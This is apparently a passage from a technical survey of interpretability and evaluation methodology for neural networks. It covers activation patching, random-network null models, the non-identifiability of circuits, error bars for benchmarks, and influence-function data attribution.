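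They also point out that in the work on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and many directions could do that. This weakens the evidence about stored facts, though not the mathematical link between patching and editing. The objection also suggests testing each direction on examples not used to find it, a safeguard neither side would dispute.

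### States that patching creates or misses

Dormant pathways are one consequence of a wider problem, which is that combining values from two runs can create a state that no real input would produce. Suppose that, for one kind of input, a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first value from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching enough pairs this way eventually produces a state outside the natural range, unless that range is a box aligned with the axes. They also found unnatural states when they applied three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, to real networks.

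Such states are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but they mislead when they activate parts of the network that are inactive on real inputs. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, inputs of class A activate either the first or the second of three hidden units, and inputs of class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation makes the network answer A, as a researcher would predict. But for one of the two class B inputs, the answer comes from the third unit, which no real input activates. The output matches the prediction but doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

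A patch can also appear harmless in every context a researcher tests but change the output in another. To reduce these risks, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to distributed alignment search to keep patched activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the two closer together without lowering accuracy. In artificial tasks, the directions found with the penalty also transferred better to new classes. But the penalty reduces all departures from the natural range, harmful or not, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell which are harmful.

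Patching one part at a time also misses states that circuit explanations rely on. Suppose head A feeds head B. If a researcher patches A, B recomputes its output in response. If she patches B, A keeps its clean value. She never sees A changed while B takes a value of her choosing, so she cannot tell whether the effect she measured for B still holds after A has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that two hypotheses can agree on every single-part experiment and disagree about this. Their test uses four outputs:

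Y(both changed) − Y(A changed, B held clean) − Y(B changed) + Y(neither changed).

The result is zero if B's effect stays the same. Kadu and colleagues tried this on name movers and the earlier heads that steer their attention. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62 percent of its typical size, averaged over the tested states. The largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4 percent. The changes were also small in a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive, and they describe the result as exploratory.

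This is encouraging for people who reuse measured effects, but it is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for the same name movers. Kadu and colleagues changed one earlier head at a time and held the name mover's output fixed, so the earlier head could not influence it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared runs in which the whole rest of the model had processed a different prompt.

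### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues trace many disputes of this kind to a mismatch between the evidence and the claim. They use refusal to illustrate the three rungs of the causal ladder.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
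| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect will hold for new attacks |
| On one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a certain change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked on that prompt | It would work on other prompts |

They used this scheme to classify 186 claims in 50 papers, assigning verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs, and found that about half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Authors may use these words loosely, so the result is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false conclusions. The gap between the second and third rungs is also narrower than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt.

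The main reply to Joshi and colleagues is pragmatic. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should judge methods by their success on test tasks chosen to stand in for the researchers' real goals. Researchers have often obtained useful results without proof of identification. They have induced refusals by adding a vector to a model's activations, and have taught chess grandmasters concepts extracted from a chess-playing network. A developer who needs a filter for toxic text can measure whether it works, and may not care whether it has found the model's own concept of toxicity.

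Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the test and fail elsewhere. Probes that performed well in training have failed on data from new sources, and models edited to change a fact have returned to the original answer when someone rephrased the question. The pragmatic approach is enough when a developer can test a method under the conditions in which she will use it. She can't test it against attacks that nobody has invented yet, so she needs some other reason to expect her results to hold for them. A proof of identification can provide that reason, but only if its assumptions hold for the model, and she has to check those by experiment too.

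### Choosing the variables

Both sides of that argument assume that researchers know which variables they are studying. The statistician David Freedman warned in 1991 that no statistical technique can replace finding out what one's data mean. He held up the example of John Snow, who showed that cholera spreads through water by going door to door in London in 1854 to learn which company supplied each household. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán similarly argued in 2016 that the question of whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until someone specifies how people's weight would change and over what period.

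In 2026 a researcher extended this argument to language models. Someone who says that an attention head causes truthfulness must first decide what counts as truthful, and causal inference can't help with that decision because its methods start from variables that are already defined. Each choice of variables also excludes every hypothesis that would need different ones. On this view, the choice is unavoidably subjective, and a method that discovers variables automatically only moves it into the data and the constraints on the search. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a search that may use any transformation can match any network to any algorithm. Restricting the search to linear transformations prevents this, but the restriction is itself a choice, which people can justify only by looking at the results.

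The proposed remedy is to define each variable in ordinary language, have a language model judge whether a text fits the definition, and have people check a sample of its judgements. Researchers would publish this procedure with their code, so that others could dispute the definition of "helpful" instead of discovering later that they had been using the word differently.

The best reply is that a subjective choice of question does not make the answer subjective. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that can be told apart with a magnet but not by look or weight. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them from that data, whatever a researcher calls her variables. Once she has stated which inputs and interventions are available, which variables she can tell apart is a matter of fact. Her choice of variables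 can also fail, because patching a proposed variable may not have the predicted effect on new prompts.

This reply doesn't undermine the case for publishing definitions, but it weakens the idea that human inspection is the final test. People readily find meaning in arbitrary groupings, as they have with clusters of words produced by topic models, and a network may rely on distinctions for which there is no word. Checking labels by hand can establish that a variable matches what people mean by "truthful", but an intervention is needed to determine whether the model uses that variable.

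## Significance tests, error bars and identifiability in interpretability and evaluation

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead fish for *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* and ran a separate significance test on each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a brain image. At their threshold of 0.001, a voxel containing only noise has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, so about eight false positives should occur by chance. Even after they discarded clusters of fewer than three voxels, 16 voxels passed, some of them in the salmon's brain cavity. Smoothing the image makes neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives tend to occur in clusters.

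A correction for multiple comparisons makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5 percent, each voxel would need a p-value below about 0.000006. A less strict alternative limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Bennett and colleagues applied one correction of each kind, using a version of the first that allows for correlated voxels. No voxel passed either correction, even when they relaxed the limit from 5 to 25 percent.

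All the major software packages already offered such corrections. In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues found that between 60 and 75 percent of the 2008 brain-imaging papers in each of five journals had used one. But corrections also hide real effects that are too weak to pass. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) recommend showing results below the threshold in fainter colours instead of leaving them out, since a region that fails the test may still have a nonzero effect.

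### Random networks as null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model from Google, with random rather than trained weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. They ran a separate test for each main direction of variation in each layer, and several correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. Each was weak, and a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them.

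In a second result from the same network, a probe trained on the random activations predicted sentiment better than chance. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so the average of a sentence's vectors contains information about which words occur in it, and a probe can learn that some words are more common in bad reviews. The probe's predictive accuracy is therefore real, even though the network does not compute sentiment.

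The remedy is to compare the trained model with random networks instead of with guessing. A researcher trains a probe on the real model and on B copies with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies whose probe does at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 100 random copies of the network, the trained model passes at the 0.05 level if no more than four of them match it. Twenty copies are enough if none match it. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. When the probes were tested on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed.

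The sentiment result shows that a comparison with guessing credits the network with information that was already in the words. BERT may still represent sentiment, since the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers and a more sensitive test might have detected it.

Different null models rule out different explanations. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was choosing between two possible capitals for a country. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they take on questions about other countries did not change the lead, because their activations are nearly constant across questions. The model needs that constant signal, but there is no evidence that the neurons carry any information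 about a particular capital. The comparison with random neurons alone would not have shown this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample or the random seed, or the researcher ran many tests without a correction.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
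- Mismatch: the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about, as when a researcher reports that a layer computes sentiment because a probe can read sentiment from it.

Larger samples and corrections reduce estimation error, and null models expose many mismatches. Researchers can detect misspecification from a poor fit if they report the fit. None of these measures helps with non-identifiability, because two incompatible explanations can both fit well and beat every random network.

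### Hypothesis tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual expectations about circuits into three strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the whole model should each outperform the other on about half of the examples. In the independence test, the performance of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to that of the original model. In the minimality test, removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random. Because this test covers many connections, they applied the Bonferroni correction.

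Of the six circuits they tested, two were the known circuits of programs compiled with Tracr and four came from trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Durs" as "Dursley" when that name has already occurred. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in code documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
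| Two compiled programs | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Later year in a range | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The two circuits that failed every test are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits came from much smaller transformers. Passing a test is also limited evidence that a circuit has the desired property, because each test takes this as its null hypothesis and the circuit passes unless the data contradict it. Small samples make passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass the first two tests.

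Shi and colleagues also ran more lenient tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than most random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. But both also contain many connections they don't need. Removing about half of the connections from the circuit that handles years, and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, had little effect on how well each matched the model.

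### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly. Take the earlier network in which either of two parts is enough to produce a 1, and suppose that both parts copy the same input of 0 or 1. The first part alone, the second part alone and the two together all reproduce the network's behaviour without error. Preferring the smallest circuit makes the problem worse, because it rules out the pair, which is the correct description, and does not decide between the two single parts.

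*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how further interventions narrow the candidate circuits to one. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces the first part to 1, the network outputs 1, but a circuit with only the second part predicts 0, so it is ruled out. Forcing the second part to 1 rules out the circuit with only the first part, leaving the circuit with both. More experiments can never enlarge the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, however, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidates.

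*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) measures the extent of the identifiability problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that made no errors.

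Next, they tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. The same neuron can often be interpreted as more than one gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts anything above 0.25 as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 0.75. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

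Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, as researchers do in causal abstraction, starting with two candidate algorithms for "exclusive or". They looked for groups of neurons that responded to interchange interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network.

| | Hidden layers of 2 neurons | Hidden layers of 5 neurons |
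|---|---|---|
| Median number of circuit interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median number of perfect matches to an algorithm | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect match. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out at least 30 percent of the network. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the counts, perhaps because it leaves less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

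Some of this disagreement comes from the requirement that every neuron be a logic gate. The neuron in the example counts its inputs, so a researcher who could describe it as a counter would not have to choose between OR and AND. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues more generally that interpretations depend on the chosen level of abstraction and so cannot be unique. But the level of abstraction does not explain why 85 different sets of connections each perform the whole task.

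### Whether larger models have the same problem

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but Yavuz tested every subset of a small group of neurons. He used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital, Paris. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, he selected 12 neurons for each question and set them to the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. The model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "France", in 28 of 32 cases, and random neurons never had this effect.

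Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference. This was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, though he chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. A correct demonstration that 12 particular neurons control an answer can therefore still mislead readers about how many neurons are needed, or which ones.

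Results also vary with the settings researchers choose. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small thousands of times, varying seven choices on which researchers differ, such as how to score a circuit and what to substitute for a removed activation. He took every option from a published implementation. He then summarized each circuit's location and size in a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Of the 7,561 combinations that yielded a circuit, 48 percent placed it mainly in the early layers and 44 percent in the late ones. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73 percent of the time.

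That figure overstates the instability, because some settings produce circuits of 10 connections and others produce circuits of 10,000. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for random circuits. The search finds something real about the model, but two auditors using it would contradict each other too often for a regulator to rely on either. Mahale studied only one model and one task.

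Different circuits might be versions of a single mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes cases where changing the input text produced structurally different circuits for the same computation. Mahale checked for this and found that his circuits agreed in function barely more often than chance. Circuits also depend on how finely researchers divide the model. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward networks are consistent across inputs but look much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but change with the input.

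### Algorithms found in untrained networks

The problem is even more serious for causal abstraction if researchers put no limits on how they translate between activations and the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested this on the indirect-object task with Pythia, a family of language models. They hypothesized that the model tracks a single variable, whether the two names come in the same order both times or in reverse order the second time. They trained a translation to make interchange interventions on that variable produce the predicted names. When the translation was an eight-layer neural network, the predictions were right 100 percent of the time, even for Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

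The proof that an unrestricted search can match any network to any algorithm for the same task mainly assumes that every input produces a different activation in each layer and that, for any output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently complex translation can then identify the input from its activation and substitute an activation that leads to the required answer. The match therefore comes from the translation, and the experiment provides no information about the network.

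Two restrictions make the method informative again. One is to allow only linear translations. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear translation's accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability and was close to perfect only at the end. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which is not always true. Even the linear translation may have learned part of the task, since it was sometimes more accurate than the model. *Parasite Features* (2026) also shows that linear translations can combine causally unrelated features to imitate a variable.

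The other restriction is to test the translation on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex translation failed. The failure is better evidence than a high score on familiar names, because an algorithm for finding the indirect object should work for any name. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) goes further and treats generalization to new inputs as part of what it means to implement an algorithm. Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights. If it succeeds there, success on the trained model means little.

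### When an explanation needs to be unique

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness may be the wrong standard. On the pragmatic view described in the previous section, several explanations can be equally good if each helps people predict and control the model. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists can use either without deciding which is true.

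The comparison works only where the competing explanations make the same predictions. In the network with two copying parts, all three circuits predict the same output for every input, so any of them can be used to predict the output. But someone who wants to switch the behaviour off, and believes the circuit that contains only the first part, will disable that part and the second will keep the behaviour going. For control, it matters whether the explanations that fit the evidence agree about the planned intervention.

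*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view of explanation, but it recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit when they cannot narrow them to one. In the example, they would report that either part is enough, which is what she needs to know. A claim that an explanation is useful has to pass the same tests as any other claim, since a probe's high accuracy at predicting sentiment may not depend on the model's training at all.

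### Error bars for benchmark scores

Evaluation has a simpler version of the first of the four failures. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of questions that its makers could have asked. If a model answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

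If a model answers 70 percent of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is 1.4 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 73 percent.

Questions often come in groups, such as several about the same passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Social scientists deal with this by using clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the calculation. For groups of equal size m with a correlation of r between answers in the same group, the result is

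clustered SE = SE × √( 1 + (m − 1) × r ).

If the 1,000 questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the benchmark is only as informative as one with 182 independent questions. The standard error rises from 1.4 to 3.4 points, and the interval runs from about 63 to 77 percent.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both versions for the company's models on three real benchmarks.

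| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ simple error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

A developer comparing two models can often get a more precise result, without writing new questions, by calculating the difference in their scores question by question. Suppose one model scores 70 percent and another 73 percent on the same 1,000 independent questions. If she treats the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, and a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. But models tend to miss the same questions. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the question-by-question calculation reduces the standard error to 1.4 points, and the gap becomes statistically significant.

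When a model's answers vary, asking each question several times also makes its score more precise. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A second answer to each question reduces the variance of the score by a third, and even unlimited answers would reduce it by only two thirds. The remaining variance comes from which questions are in the benchmark. Miller advises against making the model less random to reduce the variance, because this changes the behaviour being measured and can even increase the variance.

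The multiple-comparisons problem in the dead salmon study also affects benchmark evaluations. If a developer tests two equally good models on 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one benchmark will show a difference significant at the 0.05 level. Reporting only that benchmark is the same mistake as reporting only the active voxels in a brain scan.

These error bars describe the uncertainty from a limited sample of questions. They are too narrow if a benchmark's makers chose questions for convenience, and they do not show whether the questions measure the intended ability.

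In November 2024, Miller found that developers usually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was significant. Error bars were "noticeably absent" from most question-and-answer benchmarks. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models included them but did not account for clustering, so its intervals for reading comprehension were probably too narrow. A 2025 survey of 445 benchmarks found that only about 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Formal expectations are now higher. For example, the author checklist attached to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) calls for error bars on the main results, with an explanation of what variation they capture and how they were calculated. There is much less evidence about how often laboratories and outside evaluators met that standard in their 2025 and 2026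 reports.

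## Influence functions: tracing a model's output to its training data

In the 1970s, statisticians developed ways to measure how much an estimate depends on a single data point. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, and removing the 10 lowers it by 2. Refitting a large model once for every data point is much harder than recalculating a mean. Instead of deleting a point, the influence function uses a derivative to measure how fast the estimate changes as that point's weight increases slightly. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces the influence function to Frank Hampel's work of 1974. In 1977, R. Dennis Cook studied the influence of single data points in regression, where one unusual observation can tilt the fitted line.

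If the 10 gets a small extra weight ε, the mean becomes (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), which initially rises at a rate of 10 − 4 = 6. Each of the four points starts with a weight of 1/4, so removing the 10 means setting ε to −1/4. The estimated change is therefore −1/4 × 6 = −1.5, compared with a true change of −2. The estimate falls short because the three remaining points each count for more once the 10 is gone. With 1,000 points, the error would be only 0.1 percent of the true change. The error grows with the share of the data removed. Without both 3 and 10, the mean falls by 2.5, but the two estimates add up to a fall of only 1.25.

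### The formula and its assumptions

Koh and Liang applied this idea to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a model trained on n examples, removing the example z changes the loss on a test example by approximately

(1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which gives the rate at which that loss changes with each of the model's parameters. If it is zero, the estimated effect of removing z is zero too.
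- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives a large shift in directions where the training data constrain the parameters only weakly.
- ∇L(test) converts the shift in parameters into a change in loss on the test example.

For the mean, the loss is half the squared distance to each point. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and H is 1, so the parameter shifts by 1/4 × (−6) = −1.5, as before.

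Deep networks usually violate the two assumptions described earlier, that there is a unique optimum and that training has reached it. If the optimum isn't unique, "the model trained without z" could refer to many different models, and if training stopped before reaching it, retraining would move the parameters for reasons unrelated to z. Removing z must also be a small enough change for the derivative to remain accurate.

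The Hessian is also very large. For the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, it would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided building it by using algorithms that need only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

### Early successes and failures

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a network with 2,616 parameters that classified handwritten digits. They removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn and continued training. Although the network had not converged, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

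Koh and Liang's most striking applications used simpler models. In one, they trained a logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing all but four young children from the data. Three of those four had returned, and the model misclassified many other children. When they traced one of these errors, the four children had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest. In another experiment, they used influence scores to make an imperceptible change to a single training image. After retraining, the change reversed the model's prediction on a chosen test image in 335 of 591 cases. They retrained only the network's last layer, which amounts to logistic regression and so satisfies the assumption of a unique optimum.

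Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence functions on networks of different sizes. They started with a tiny iris-flower classifier whose Hessian they could calculate exactly. When they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.51 without weight decay. On handwritten digits, they examined the 40 most influential examples for the test image with the highest loss. The correlation fell from 0.87 in Koh and Liang's small network to 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. For two test images from ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, it was below 0.15.

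Weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, some networks gave better estimates without it. The ImageNet result is also hard to interpret because the comparison was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer on all the images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one training image.

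### What the estimate tracks

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three arise because the formula describes a different experiment:

- Retraining from scratch can lead to a different optimum from the one near the existing network.
- Researchers add a damping term to make H invertible, which also keeps the parameters close to their current values.
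- If training stopped early, retraining includes the effect of training for longer.

The other two are calculation errors, which come from using a straight-line approximation and from inverting H only approximately. The first three parts accounted for most of the gap across the tasks tested.

Bae and colleagues then defined the experiment that the formula does describe. The finished network is trained to do worse on one example, with penalties for changing its weights and its predictions on the training data. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the resulting network. The table shows the rank correlation between influence estimates and three kinds of actual result, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

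| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They removed only 20 randomly chosen examples per network, so the individual figures are imprecise. But the first and last columns differ in the same way for every network.

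Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which doesn't require an exact prediction of retraining. That is reasonable for a developer who will check the flagged examples anyway. The PBRF is less useful to a novelist who wants to know whether a model could have imitated her without her books, because she is asking about a model that wasn't trained on them. High agreement with the PBRF shows that the calculation is accurate, but each user still has to decide whether it is the right one for their purpose. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the removal of groups of examples, still uses the PBRF as a reference.

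### Language models and the cost of checking

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended the method to language models with at least 810 million parameters. They used EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two smaller matrices. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this replaces about 5.6 trillion entries with 10 million. They checked their estimates against the PBRF rather than models retrained from scratch.

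The standard test against retraining is now the linear datamodeling score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time.
2. Train a model on each subset, preferably several times with different random seeds, and record its average output on a test example.
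3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between predictions and outputs, and average it over test examples.

For one test of GPT-2, Vary and colleagues fine-tuned the model 8,000 times, using 20 random seeds for each of 400 subsets of the data. Repetition matters because two models trained on the same data can differ. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the variance from random seeds was 3.43 times the variance from the choice of data. By their formula, even a perfect prediction of the average output would correlate at only about 0.48 with the outputs of single runs. Their correction for this noise reproduced the usual five-seed score with between a fifth and half as many runs.

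The problem is worse when only one example is removed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found almost no correlation between predicted and actual effects in single runs of a small network, but a clear one after averaging over many seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a test on GPT-2. The test needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of removing 50 text sequences. Some of the early failures may therefore have come from noisy retraining as well as poor estimates.

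### Differentiating through training

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed the noise by fixing the random seed, which keeps the starting weights and the order of examples the same. They ask how a particular model would have turned out with different data. Because training is then a fixed sequence of calculations, their method can work backwards through every step to compute the exact derivative of the output with respect to the weight given to each training example. The method doesn't require training to converge or the optimum to be unique.

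When random 1 percent subsets of CIFAR-10 were removed, the predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, repeated the comparison with 400 retrained versions of GPT-2.

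| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of training, each treated as uniform | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC also uses a linear approximation, so its accuracy suggests the approximation was not the main weakness of the earlier methods. However, the comparison favours MAGIC, because the other methods are designed to predict an average over seeds rather than one particular run. In a different set-up, Vary and colleagues averaged EK-FAC over ten models and each retrained output over five seeds, and measured a score of 0.464. Seed noise was low in that experiment, so it explains little of the remaining error.

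Calculating the exact derivative takes about as much computation as training the model, and must be done separately for each output of interest. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) develops a way to handle many outputs. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights on the data changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that the validity of the attributions depends on the training recipe.

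An attribution method can get a high datamodeling score without capturing how training examples work together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes four groups of training data and a model that succeeds if it is trained on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. Removing any single group changes nothing, and neither does removing 1 and 3, but removing 1 and 2 makes the model fail. No set of individual scores can add up to these results, including Shapley values, which would give each group 1/4.

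### Finding the data that taught a behaviour

Many users want to find the texts from which a model learned something. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by training language models from scratch, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test items that only the model trained on all the sentences got right, then checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences were among those removed.

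In the model trained on the most text, the share reached 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", it was at most 30 percent in that model, although BM25, a search formula that matches words, reached 100 percent. Models trained on less text gave clearly better results for reflexives. For facts, the best shares were 35 percent in a corpus of openly licensed text and 26 percent in Wikipedia.

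Some of the apparent misses may be real influences. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could also help a model learn to write "himself". Of the top-ranked sentences for Wikipedia facts, 66 percent mentioned only one of the fact's two names, such as Paris without France. A model may partly learn to guess common answers from such sentences. Even removing the supporting sentences only lowered accuracy from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on the facts that Wikipedia covered. The experiment removed each set as a whole, so it cannot show whether a particular high-ranked sentence mattered.

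Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts so that it would not already know them. EK-FAC found 70 percent of the relevant documents when one document stated each fact, but only 45 percent when 50 did. Removing one of 50 documents that state the same fact may have almost no effect on the model, so the decline is not necessarily an error in estimating influence. However, someone tracing the fact wants to find all 50.

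Yu and colleagues identified a cause in the gradient, which under the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p for each word, where p is the probability the model gives that word. Once the model has learned a fact, p is close to 1 and the words that state the fact add little to the gradient. They removed the factor by calculating gradients with a different loss. On a separate benchmark, they deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. With the new loss, the resulting drop in factual accuracy rose from 8 to 40 percent for one method, TRAK. The new score no longer estimates the effect of leaving out one document, but it is better for finding groups of documents that matter together.

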